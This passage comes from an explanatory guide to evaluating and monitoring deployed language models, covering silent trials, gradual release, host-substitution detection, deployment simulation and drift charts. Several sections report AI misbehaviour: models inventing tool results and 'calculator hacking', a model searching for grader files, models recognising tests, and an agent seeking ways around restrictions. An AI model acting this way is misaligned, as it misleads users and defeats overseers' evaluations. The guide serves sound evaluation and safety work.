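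Targeted cases are another way to avoid dilution. A program can search every reply to an English question for Thai or Chinese characters, and it needs no reference answers to do so. These characters should almost never appear, so even a few are strong evidence of a fault, though they would hardly change an accuracy score.

### Three product changes in Claude Code

In spring 2026, Claude Code users again complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that three changes to the product around the model were the cause this time. The changes did not affect customers whose own software called Claude through Anthropic's API (its interface for programs), so running test cases through the API would not have detected the worse answers that Claude Code users were getting.

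On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the screen seem frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company thought this was a good trade, but users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had measured the drop in quality but misjudged how much it mattered.

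The change of 26 March contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept losing its record of why it had done things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

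A test suite that runs its cases back to back could not have triggered this bug, however many cases it had, because it never leaves a session idle for an hour. The suite could have triggered it with one case that paused for an hour and then continued for several turns.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. The line limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. In a later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line included, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

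Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a waiting period and a gradual release.

The water company can test prompt 17 the same way, by removing one instruction at a time and rerunning the labelled emails. It should use its development emails for this, not the locked test set.

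### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on live inputs, but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. The water company could run its language model on every incoming email for a month while the keyword filter kept sorting them. The company would learn whether the model received complete emails, answered in time and coped with the emails sent during a burst main. The model's mistakes would do no harm, because the duty team would still rely on the filter.

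*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing a baby's swollen kidney. The model's AUC was 0.90 in earlier tests but 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently on new patients. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for these problems, using the first silent dataset as development data, the AUC was 0.85–0.91 in two further silent datasets.

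In pathology, *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* (Polit, Bahmad and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes verification on curated data from validation in the working laboratory. A curated set might leave out slides with folded tissue or faint stain, which a laboratory has to handle. The *Swiss digital pathology recommendations* require every institute to validate AI tools internally, even officially certified ones, in a study that closely imitates the real clinical environment. Institutes must validate again after a significant change to any component, and a diagnosis made with AI should include a version number. Formal guidelines are still scarce. In 2024, Hanna, Olson and colleagues wrote in *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* that laboratories had none for either verification or validation.

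A silent trial needs reference answers, and many have lacked good ones. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site had established about the patients. The water company's duty officers could provide reference answers by labelling a random sample of each day's emails.

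Hiding a system's outputs from clinicians during a test can make the test easier to approve, as well as protecting patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an AI system for chest X-rays first ran in the UK's National Health Service with its outputs hidden from radiologists. Hospital managers could approve this as an evaluation of the service because it didn't change patients' care. The team then used the results to help choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

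A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the model's outputs, though. A duty officer might trust the model too much, or ignore it after a run of false alarms. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats silent validation as a step before using a model clinically and studying the effects of that use. None of the 59 publications it reviewed had measured how deploying a model changed clinical decisions or patients' outcomes.

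### Gradual release

In a gradual release, the new system first serves a small share of users, and its operator widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. This shows how people react to the outputs while limiting how many people a fault can harm. The operator should choose the first users at random, since volunteers may be unusually patient or skilled. It should also keep each user on the same version, because some faults appear only over several messages.

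A small release limits harm but makes the comparison between versions less precise. Suppose the water company sends 10,000 replies a month that its model drafted, staff judge every one, and about 90% are good. If the new version writes 5% of the replies, the estimated difference in the share of good replies has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and the company has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 3.9 points. If each version writes half the replies, the company has the same chance of detecting a drop of about 1.7 points. A 5% release is therefore good for catching serious faults, but the company needs a later stage to catch subtler ones.

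Even with enough users, a one-day release could miss a fault that appears only at weekends or when a customer returns to an old conversation. The company should decide in advance how long each stage will last and what result will make it go back to the old version. It also has to compare results between the groups. If staff look only at total complaints, a fault in the 5% group will be diluted, as the misrouted requests at Anthropic were.

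### Checking which model a host is running

Many companies use a language model through a host, which runs the model on its own servers and returns only the text. The host could save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely, or by replacing it with a cheaper one. It could also get the settings wrong by mistake. A customer can look for such changes without access to the servers.

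The simplest way to check whether a model has changed is to send a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with stored ones, but most prompts don't reveal small changes. When a host sets the temperature (the amount of randomness) to its minimum, a model nearly always chooses its top-scoring next word, and a slight change to the model usually leaves the same word on top. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, instead look for prompts on which two words are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can alter how often it chooses each one. They send random prompts three times each, keep those that give more than one answer, and record how often each answer occurs. Later, they send the same prompts again and compare the frequencies.

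Finding enough suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that needs only the model's text output. It can show that something has changed since the first measurement, but not whether the change made the answers worse or whether the host was running the right model to begin with.

### Comparing samples of text

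To check a host against a reference, a customer can compare two collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in four steps:

1. Choose about 20–25 prompts that represent the task.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the host and ten from a trusted copy of the model, with the same settings.
3. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character, and use these similarities to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, as when comparing whole records.
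4. Find out how large a discrepancy arises by chance, either by drawing more samples from the trusted copy or by shuffling the two sets of answers together.

In simulations, this method detected changes such as quantization with a median power of 77.4%. The researchers then tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. But the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on a programming test, so this method can't replace labelled cases.

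Anyone can download Llama and run a trusted copy as the reference, but models such as Claude can't be downloaded. For those models, a reseller's customers can use samples from the developer's own service as the reference, while the developer's direct customers can only use samples from an earlier period.

A reseller may not supply the model it claims to sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They tested eight models at each of three resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which sends set questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model that the reseller claimed. When they tried the tool on services whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services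 and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged about 5% and missed about 19%.

A reseller's service could match the fingerprint of the right model and still perform much worse than the original. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers could not tell why. A different model can also score almost as well as the original on some tests. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Qwen2.5-7B scored within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on a set of science questions but 11 points lower on competition mathematics, so a customer who checked only the science score would not have noticed a difference.

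### When a host swaps only some requests

A dishonest host can send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is called dilution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual answers that the promised model would be very unlikely to write. The method uses a separate copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer is, adjusts for the host's likely temperature, and counts the answers that remain extremely surprising. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than honest hosts' ordinary settings would produce.

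With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. On each of 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests. The researchers also adjusted a version of model equality testing to tolerate the same range of honest settings. It never detected a 10% substitution in the settings where they compared the two methods.

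The new method often missed substitutes that were close relatives of the promised model. When 10% of the short answers came from one host's copy of the previous Qwen release, it detected the substitution only 33% of the time, or 62% with 400 requests. With longer answers and another host's copy of that release, it almost never raised an alarm, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected 95% of simulated mixtures in which 15% of requests went to a substitute.

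### Test sets from the model's developer

Developers can help by publishing tests along with their own results. Moonshot AI releases the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone can host them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests hosts on tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to other software, such as a request to look up a customer's account. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the software sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot used. It records when the model calls a tool and whether the call has a valid format, then compares these results with those from Moonshot's own service.

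In the results of 15 November 2025 for the model K2 Thinking, all 1,958 tool calls from Moonshot's service and all 1,703 from the host Fireworks had a valid format. However, the model made 13% fewer calls on Fireworks for the same prompts, which checking the format alone would not have revealed.

The fault may also lie in widely used software rather than with a particular host. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run K2 on vLLM, a program for serving language models. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests with no format errors, but the engineer's first run with the published model was "broken".

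Moonshot released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company explains that many complaints about low scores came from hosts or users choosing the wrong settings, but that it also found widespread differences between its own service and others. Each check targets a particular kind of fault:

| Check | What it can expose |
|---|---|
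| Settings, before anything else | A host that doesn't enforce the required temperature and other limits |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | A basic failure in handling images, within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro, questions about images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Memory faults and damage from quantization that short answers hide |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
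| SWE-Bench, programming tasks | Failures that build up over a long task |

Moonshot's own service scores 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME 2025. A full run took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, so most customers will rely on published results or run only the checks that match their use. Moonshot has not released the programming check, because it depends on a separate testing environment.

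A host could recognise public test prompts and send them to its best servers. The water company should therefore mix its private, labelled emails into ordinary traffic, where the host can't easily tell them apart. It also needs to repeat these checks, because the host can change its model after passing.

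## Building language-model tests from real conversations

The water company can hide its test emails from a host by mixing them with ordinary traffic, but the language model still reads every email and may recognise that some are tests. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get results that are too good. It could also behave worse, for example if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

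Like any set of hard cases, hand-written tests also misrepresent ordinary use. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of 500 difficult prompts and its successor to 10%, ordinary users could still get more harmful answers from the successor, because most users ask about other things.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Tests built from real conversations can reduce both problems. Williams and colleagues' method for OpenAI's models, deployment simulation, has five steps:

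1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, using software as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader that looks for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as a forecast.
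5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The water company could do this with its model's draft replies. It would run last month's emails through the new version and judge the drafts, which no customer would see. A silent trial would take a month to collect as many emails, while a replay could finish in a day. But the company can only replay emails it has kept.

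Each replay covers a single reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. Because the old model wrote all the earlier replies, the method could still miss a fault that builds up over a conversation, like the Claude Code bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

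### Graders instead of reference answers

A replayed conversation has no reference answer. The grader judges each reply after the model has written it, so every new model needs a new round of grading.

The forecast therefore predicts how often the grader will flag replies. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 replies are harmful, and the grader flags only half of them. The forecast and the rate measured after release could then both be 10 in 100,000. This agreement would show that the replay worked well, but would not reveal the harmful replies that the grader missed both times.

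False alarms matter even more when misbehaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds about 10 flags per 100,000 replies. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, OpenAI's graders flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm and 13.7 for graphic violence. Confirming that false alarms are rare enough would require human labels on a great many harmless replies.

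Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its published safety reports. For misbehaviour such as deception, the graders also read the reasoning the model writes before its answer. They may miss such behaviour if future models' written reasoning reveals less.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, OpenAI's programming tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

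The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or messages that encourage emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

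This table gives some of the April forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting facts as true against its own reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
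| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases it studied. But the forecast for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast was well below GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate more than tripled.

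The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. It got the direction right for 12 of 13 large changes in harmful content (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it got the direction right for 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold.

The comparison with difficult prompts favours the simulation, but the evidence is weak. The difficult prompts failed to give the right direction in six cases, three of which involved extremism. Neither the old nor the new model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts gave no direction rather than a wrong one. The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, all in favour of the simulation. If the cases were independent and the methods equally good, a result this one-sided would occur about 6% of the time. Both methods used prompts from real users, so the simulation's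 advantage probably came from its representative sample rather than from hiding the test from the model.

### No overall gain over assuming no change

A forecaster could also assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This costs nothing, and for GPT-5.4 it was hard to beat. The researchers scored each forecast with the formula:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

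Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of replies flagged among N. A lower score means the outcome was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time (a p-value of 0.66), so the study found no evidence of an overall gain.

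One reason is that many rates barely changed between the two models. The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change.

The scoring formula also gives more weight to common misbehaviour. It penalises a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two 30 times as heavily at 300 flags per 100,000 as at 10. A few kinds of misbehaviour therefore determined the result, and without calculator hacking the two methods would have scored almost the same.

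The results also depended on accurate records. The team first entered GPT-5.2's rate for false facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error made the no-change forecast look worse than it was, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

The automated search for unlisted misbehaviour had one success. It found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, when the researchers later simulated that release. This fault was fairly common, so finding it is only limited evidence that the search would find others.

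### Finding the source of a forecasting error

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the old ones, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment with GPT-5.4. They could then split the error into two parts:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on the model's own conversations, replayed) × (rate on its own conversations, replayed / real rate)

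The first part measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the simulation. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, replaying the model's own conversations gives 10, and the forecast from old conversations is 12. The old conversations raise the forecast by a factor of 1.2 and the simulation halves it, so the two errors partly cancel and the forecast is 0.6 of the real rate.

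For GPT-5.4, the simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software, which they have since corrected.

The water company can run a similar check before it trusts any forecast. It would replay last month's emails with the version already in use and compare the results with the drafts that version originally produced. If the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the replay.

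The age of the conversations also matters. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. This suggests using the most recent conversations, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, so users may not have caused all the variation. For the water company, older emails are sometimes a better choice. In December, last January's emails about frozen pipes may resemble the coming month's emails more closely than October's do.

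### Simulating the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Testers can't safely let an unreleased model repeat the task on live systems, because it might delete files or leak data, the harms that the test is meant to predict.

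The researchers had a second language model write the tools' responses instead. They tried this on about 120,000 programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and gave the second model:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated call got the same result, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
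- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A different judge might still tell the endings apart, so the researchers also compared misbehaviour rates. When they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were close to the real ones.

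The simulation becomes less reliable the more the new model's approach to a task differs from the old model's, because the original conversation helps less and the second model has to invent more of the responses.

OpenAI used the method again for its September 2026 safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

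### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have access to a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published.

The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three recent models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

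Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some forecasts miss by much more than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That range is too wide to check most pass marks. The forecasts were worst for misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, both of which are rare in WildChat. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

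WildChat may be more useful for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial scenarios. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Both methods may mainly measure common faults, such as made-up facts, so this agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious ones. But it suggests that artificial tests can rank models sensibly even when they can't predict how often a failure will occur.

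### How easily models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues also checked whether replayed conversations look less like tests. They collected GPT-5.2's work on standard tests, in simulated use and in real use, and measured evaluation awareness in three ways:

| Measure | Standard tests | Simulated use | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
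| The model's reasoning states that somebody is testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how others will check or score its work | 0.84–76.0% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.12% |

The standard tests included alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, for example by giving it a chance to cheat. They also included public mathematics and programming problems, and private tests that OpenAI had never published. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of them, apparently from their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

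A difference this large could badly distort a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 conversations it classifies as real, but in only 1 of every 1,000 it classifies as tests. If it classifies 98.9% of a set of tests as tests, its measured rate will be 0.989 × 1 + 0.011 × 10, or about 1.1 per 1,000. In real use, where it classifies 5.4% of conversations as tests, the rate will be about 9.5 per 1,000. A simulation in which it classifies 5.1% of conversations as tests would also give about 9.5.

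The water company's sampled emails should have few obvious signs of a test, because customers wrote them. The emails that staff wrote to cover dangerous situations are more likely to look like tests. The company could mix the two sets and ask the model which emails are tests. If it can pick out the staff's emails, staff should rewrite them, perhaps adding the kinds of spelling mistakes and irrelevant details that customers include.

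### Two later comparisons

In a broader study, *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that models recognise tests less reliably. They gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get a task done or to measure performance. They chose the questions separately for each model because wording that works well for one can work badly for another.

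The models' AUCs for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest AUC. GPT-5.2's results in OpenAI's study correspond to an AUC of about 0.97, but the two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is better at recognising tests.

Li and colleagues also found that which model wrote a transcript affects whether it looks like a test. All the models they compared rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Authorship explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. Replacing the last few messages with another model's, even as many as nine, did not remove this effect. Comparisons of tests with real use should therefore take both from the same model or family where possible.

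A developer can also compare its own tests with ordinary conversations. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. A grader checked Beam's reasoning and replies for statements that it was being tested. On most of the company's safety tests, such statements were about as common as on ordinary prompts. The exception was a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Beam's output on these sometimes included remarks that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which the company considers potentially useful.

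The "ordinary prompts" came from WildChat rather than from people using Beam, so the comparison's reliability depends on how closely WildChat resembles Beam's real use. The result also doesn't extend to every test in the report. In a DNA-fragment design test, Beam searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but the search suggests that it was treating the task as a possible test.

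### Why silence is not evidence of unawareness

Reflection AI itself warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, show how far apart recognition and mention can be. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report them for two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

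| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Out of 1,000 tests, the newer version would mention that it was being tested in about 23 and identify about 455 as tests when asked. At least 432 of the 977 tests without a mention would then be ones it could identify. Counting only the mentions would miss these and make the newer version seem less aware of tests. The question may have made the model suspicious, though, so it may not have recognised all 432 before it was asked.

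Reading a model's internal activity might show whether it has recognized a test without saying so, but current methods aren't reliable enough. To test these methods on a model whose silent recognition they could observe, Donnelly and colleagues trained one to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention this in its reasoning. On a set of public exam questions, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers but mentioned test questions in its reasoning only 17% of the time.

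They then tried three families of methods that use a model's internal activity to predict whether the symbol would appear, but none consistently did better than chance. The symbol is an imperfect sign that a model recognises a test, because it appeared more often on ordinary WildChat conversations (14.8%) than on several sets of harmful requests. It seems to track exam-like questions more than tests in general.

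*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A low score on one measure doesn't imply a low score on another, so a report on a test needs to name the measure it used.

Researchers also disagree about how much awareness changes behaviour. Some of the studies that Donnelly and colleagues cite found that adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often a model acted covertly. Another found little or no effect on the answers of open models. A tester who finds high awareness therefore can't calculate how wrong the results are, but has less reason to rely on them. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often than its predecessor, so the evaluator Apollo Research concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's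 tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

### What realism cannot fix

Old conversations show what people asked an earlier model to do. Suppose the water company gives its model a tool for looking up repair times. The company can replay last year's emails with the tool switched on and check whether the model uses it properly. But once customers learn that they can get repair times, they may start sending five short questions a day, and last year's emails won't include any like those.

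A more capable model can also fail in ways that earlier models could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the problem. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

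Rare failures are still impractical to measure because they require such large samples. OpenAI states that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling the conversations most likely to produce failures and reweighting the results, but this works only if the old conversations include situations that could trigger the failure.

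Testers still have to invent rarer or newer situations, which a model may more easily recognise as artificial. They can avoid this by giving the model a real task with limited powers. Reflection AI has put Beam in charge of a vending business in its New York office, where it sets prices, finds suppliers and talks to customers. Spending caps and human approval of bank transfers limit the damage Beam can do, so the company records what it attempts as well as what it achieves.

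## Testing again after release

Passing a test in November is weak evidence of how a model will perform in March. By then the vendor may have updated the water company's model, and customers may be writing about different problems. Rerunning a fixed test set, with the same cases and reference answers, detects changes in the system. To detect changes outside the system, such as new kinds of customer problems, the company needs to label a fresh sample of current emails.

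Suppose the model has never sorted emails about frozen pipes well. A fixed test set collected in autumn contains no such emails, so the model's score stays at 95% through January even while customers with no water wait three days for a reply.

A fresh sample can also reveal a fault in the system, but less precisely than a fixed set. If a model is right on 90% of emails, the difference between its scores on two fresh samples of 400 has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. In the earlier example of a model whose outputs vary, running the same 400 emails five times on each version reduced that standard error to 0.7 points. The fixed set also needs no new labels, so the company can run it every night.

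### When to run each test

The company should send the fixed set through the live route on a regular schedule, and before and after every change to the system. Labelling fresh samples takes staff time, so how often to do it depends on how much harm a fault could do before the next sample. Suppose the company gets 2,500 emails a week, of which 100 are urgent. If the model's sensitivity fell from 95% to 80%, it would miss 15 more urgent emails a week. If each missed email costs £150, the fault would cost £2,250 a week, or £9,000 over four weeks if the company tests only that often. Labelling a weekly sample is worthwhile if it costs much less than the loss it could prevent and the fault is reasonably likely.

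Some events call for an extra round:

| Event | Fixed set | Fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or cut-off | Before and after the change | In the first weeks of use |
| New server, host or image software | Before and after the change | If the fixed set's score moves |
| New scanner, web form or laboratory method | Of little use, because its cases predate the change | From the new source |
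| New rule about the right answer | After correcting the reference answers | Labelled under the new rule |
| New group of users | Of little use if it leaves them out | From that group |
| Jump in complaints or in the share of cases flagged | At once | At once |

Routine technical changes belong on the list, since one of them made Anthropic's misrouting of requests much worse.

Settings calibrated for one model can also be wrong for its replacement. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), researchers switched to a smaller model in a document-retrieval system that was supposed to keep its miss rate below 10%. The miss rate averaged 9.9% when they calibrated the new model on fresh cases, but rose to 16.4% when they reused the old model's scores.

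### How a fixed set goes stale

A fixed test set becomes less useful as the emails in it grow older. Its reference answers can also go out of date. If the company decides to treat low pressure as urgent, a model that follows the new rule will lose marks on the old labels. Staff who keep seeing the same failures will adjust the prompt to fix them, and the score will rise by more than the model has improved.

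The company can check for this by running one version on the fixed set and on a fresh random sample in the same week. If the version scores 94% on 400 fixed emails and 88% on 400 fresh ones, the gap is about three standard errors. In that case the fixed set is easier than current traffic, though the company can still use it to detect a broken installation.

When the company replaces the test set, it should run the current system on both the old and new sets on the same day. If the scores are 94% and 89%, the five-point difference comes from the cases, not from a fall in quality. If a grader judges the outputs, the company should also save some old outputs and regrade them at each round, because an update to the grader could change the scores even if the model stayed the same.

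### Testing every week for a year

Suppose staff judge 100 fresh replies drafted by the company's model every week and compare the share of good ones with the usual 90%. At the 5% significance level, a model that hasn't changed has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each week. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Pooling all the replies since release makes the weekly results overlap, which lowers the chance of a false alarm. But that chance is still about 32% after 50 weekly tests.

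The Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% by 52. The company would then raise an alarm only if fewer than 80 of a week's 100 replies were good, so it would miss most moderate declines.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that classical tests lose control of false alarms because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. Some popular drift detectors have a similar weakness. ADWIN, for example, adjusts how much recent data it examines. It limits false alarms within each window, but the number of windows keeps growing.

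### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a process drifts. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small shortfalls that would be unremarkable in any single week. For the company's replies, the rule could be:

new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + (90 − this week's score) − 1.5]

The standard deviation of a weekly score is 3 points. Each week, the chart subtracts half of that, 1.5 points, from its running total. It raises an alarm when the total reaches four standard deviations, or 12 points.

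| Week | Good replies out of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 86 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 86 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 87 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 86 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 86 | 12.0 (alarm) |

None of these weeks would fail a 5% test by itself, which takes a score of 84 or lower.

If scores are roughly normally distributed, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 336 weeks and detects a lasting three-point drop after about 8 weeks on average. Checking each week separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 25 weeks to detect the same drop.

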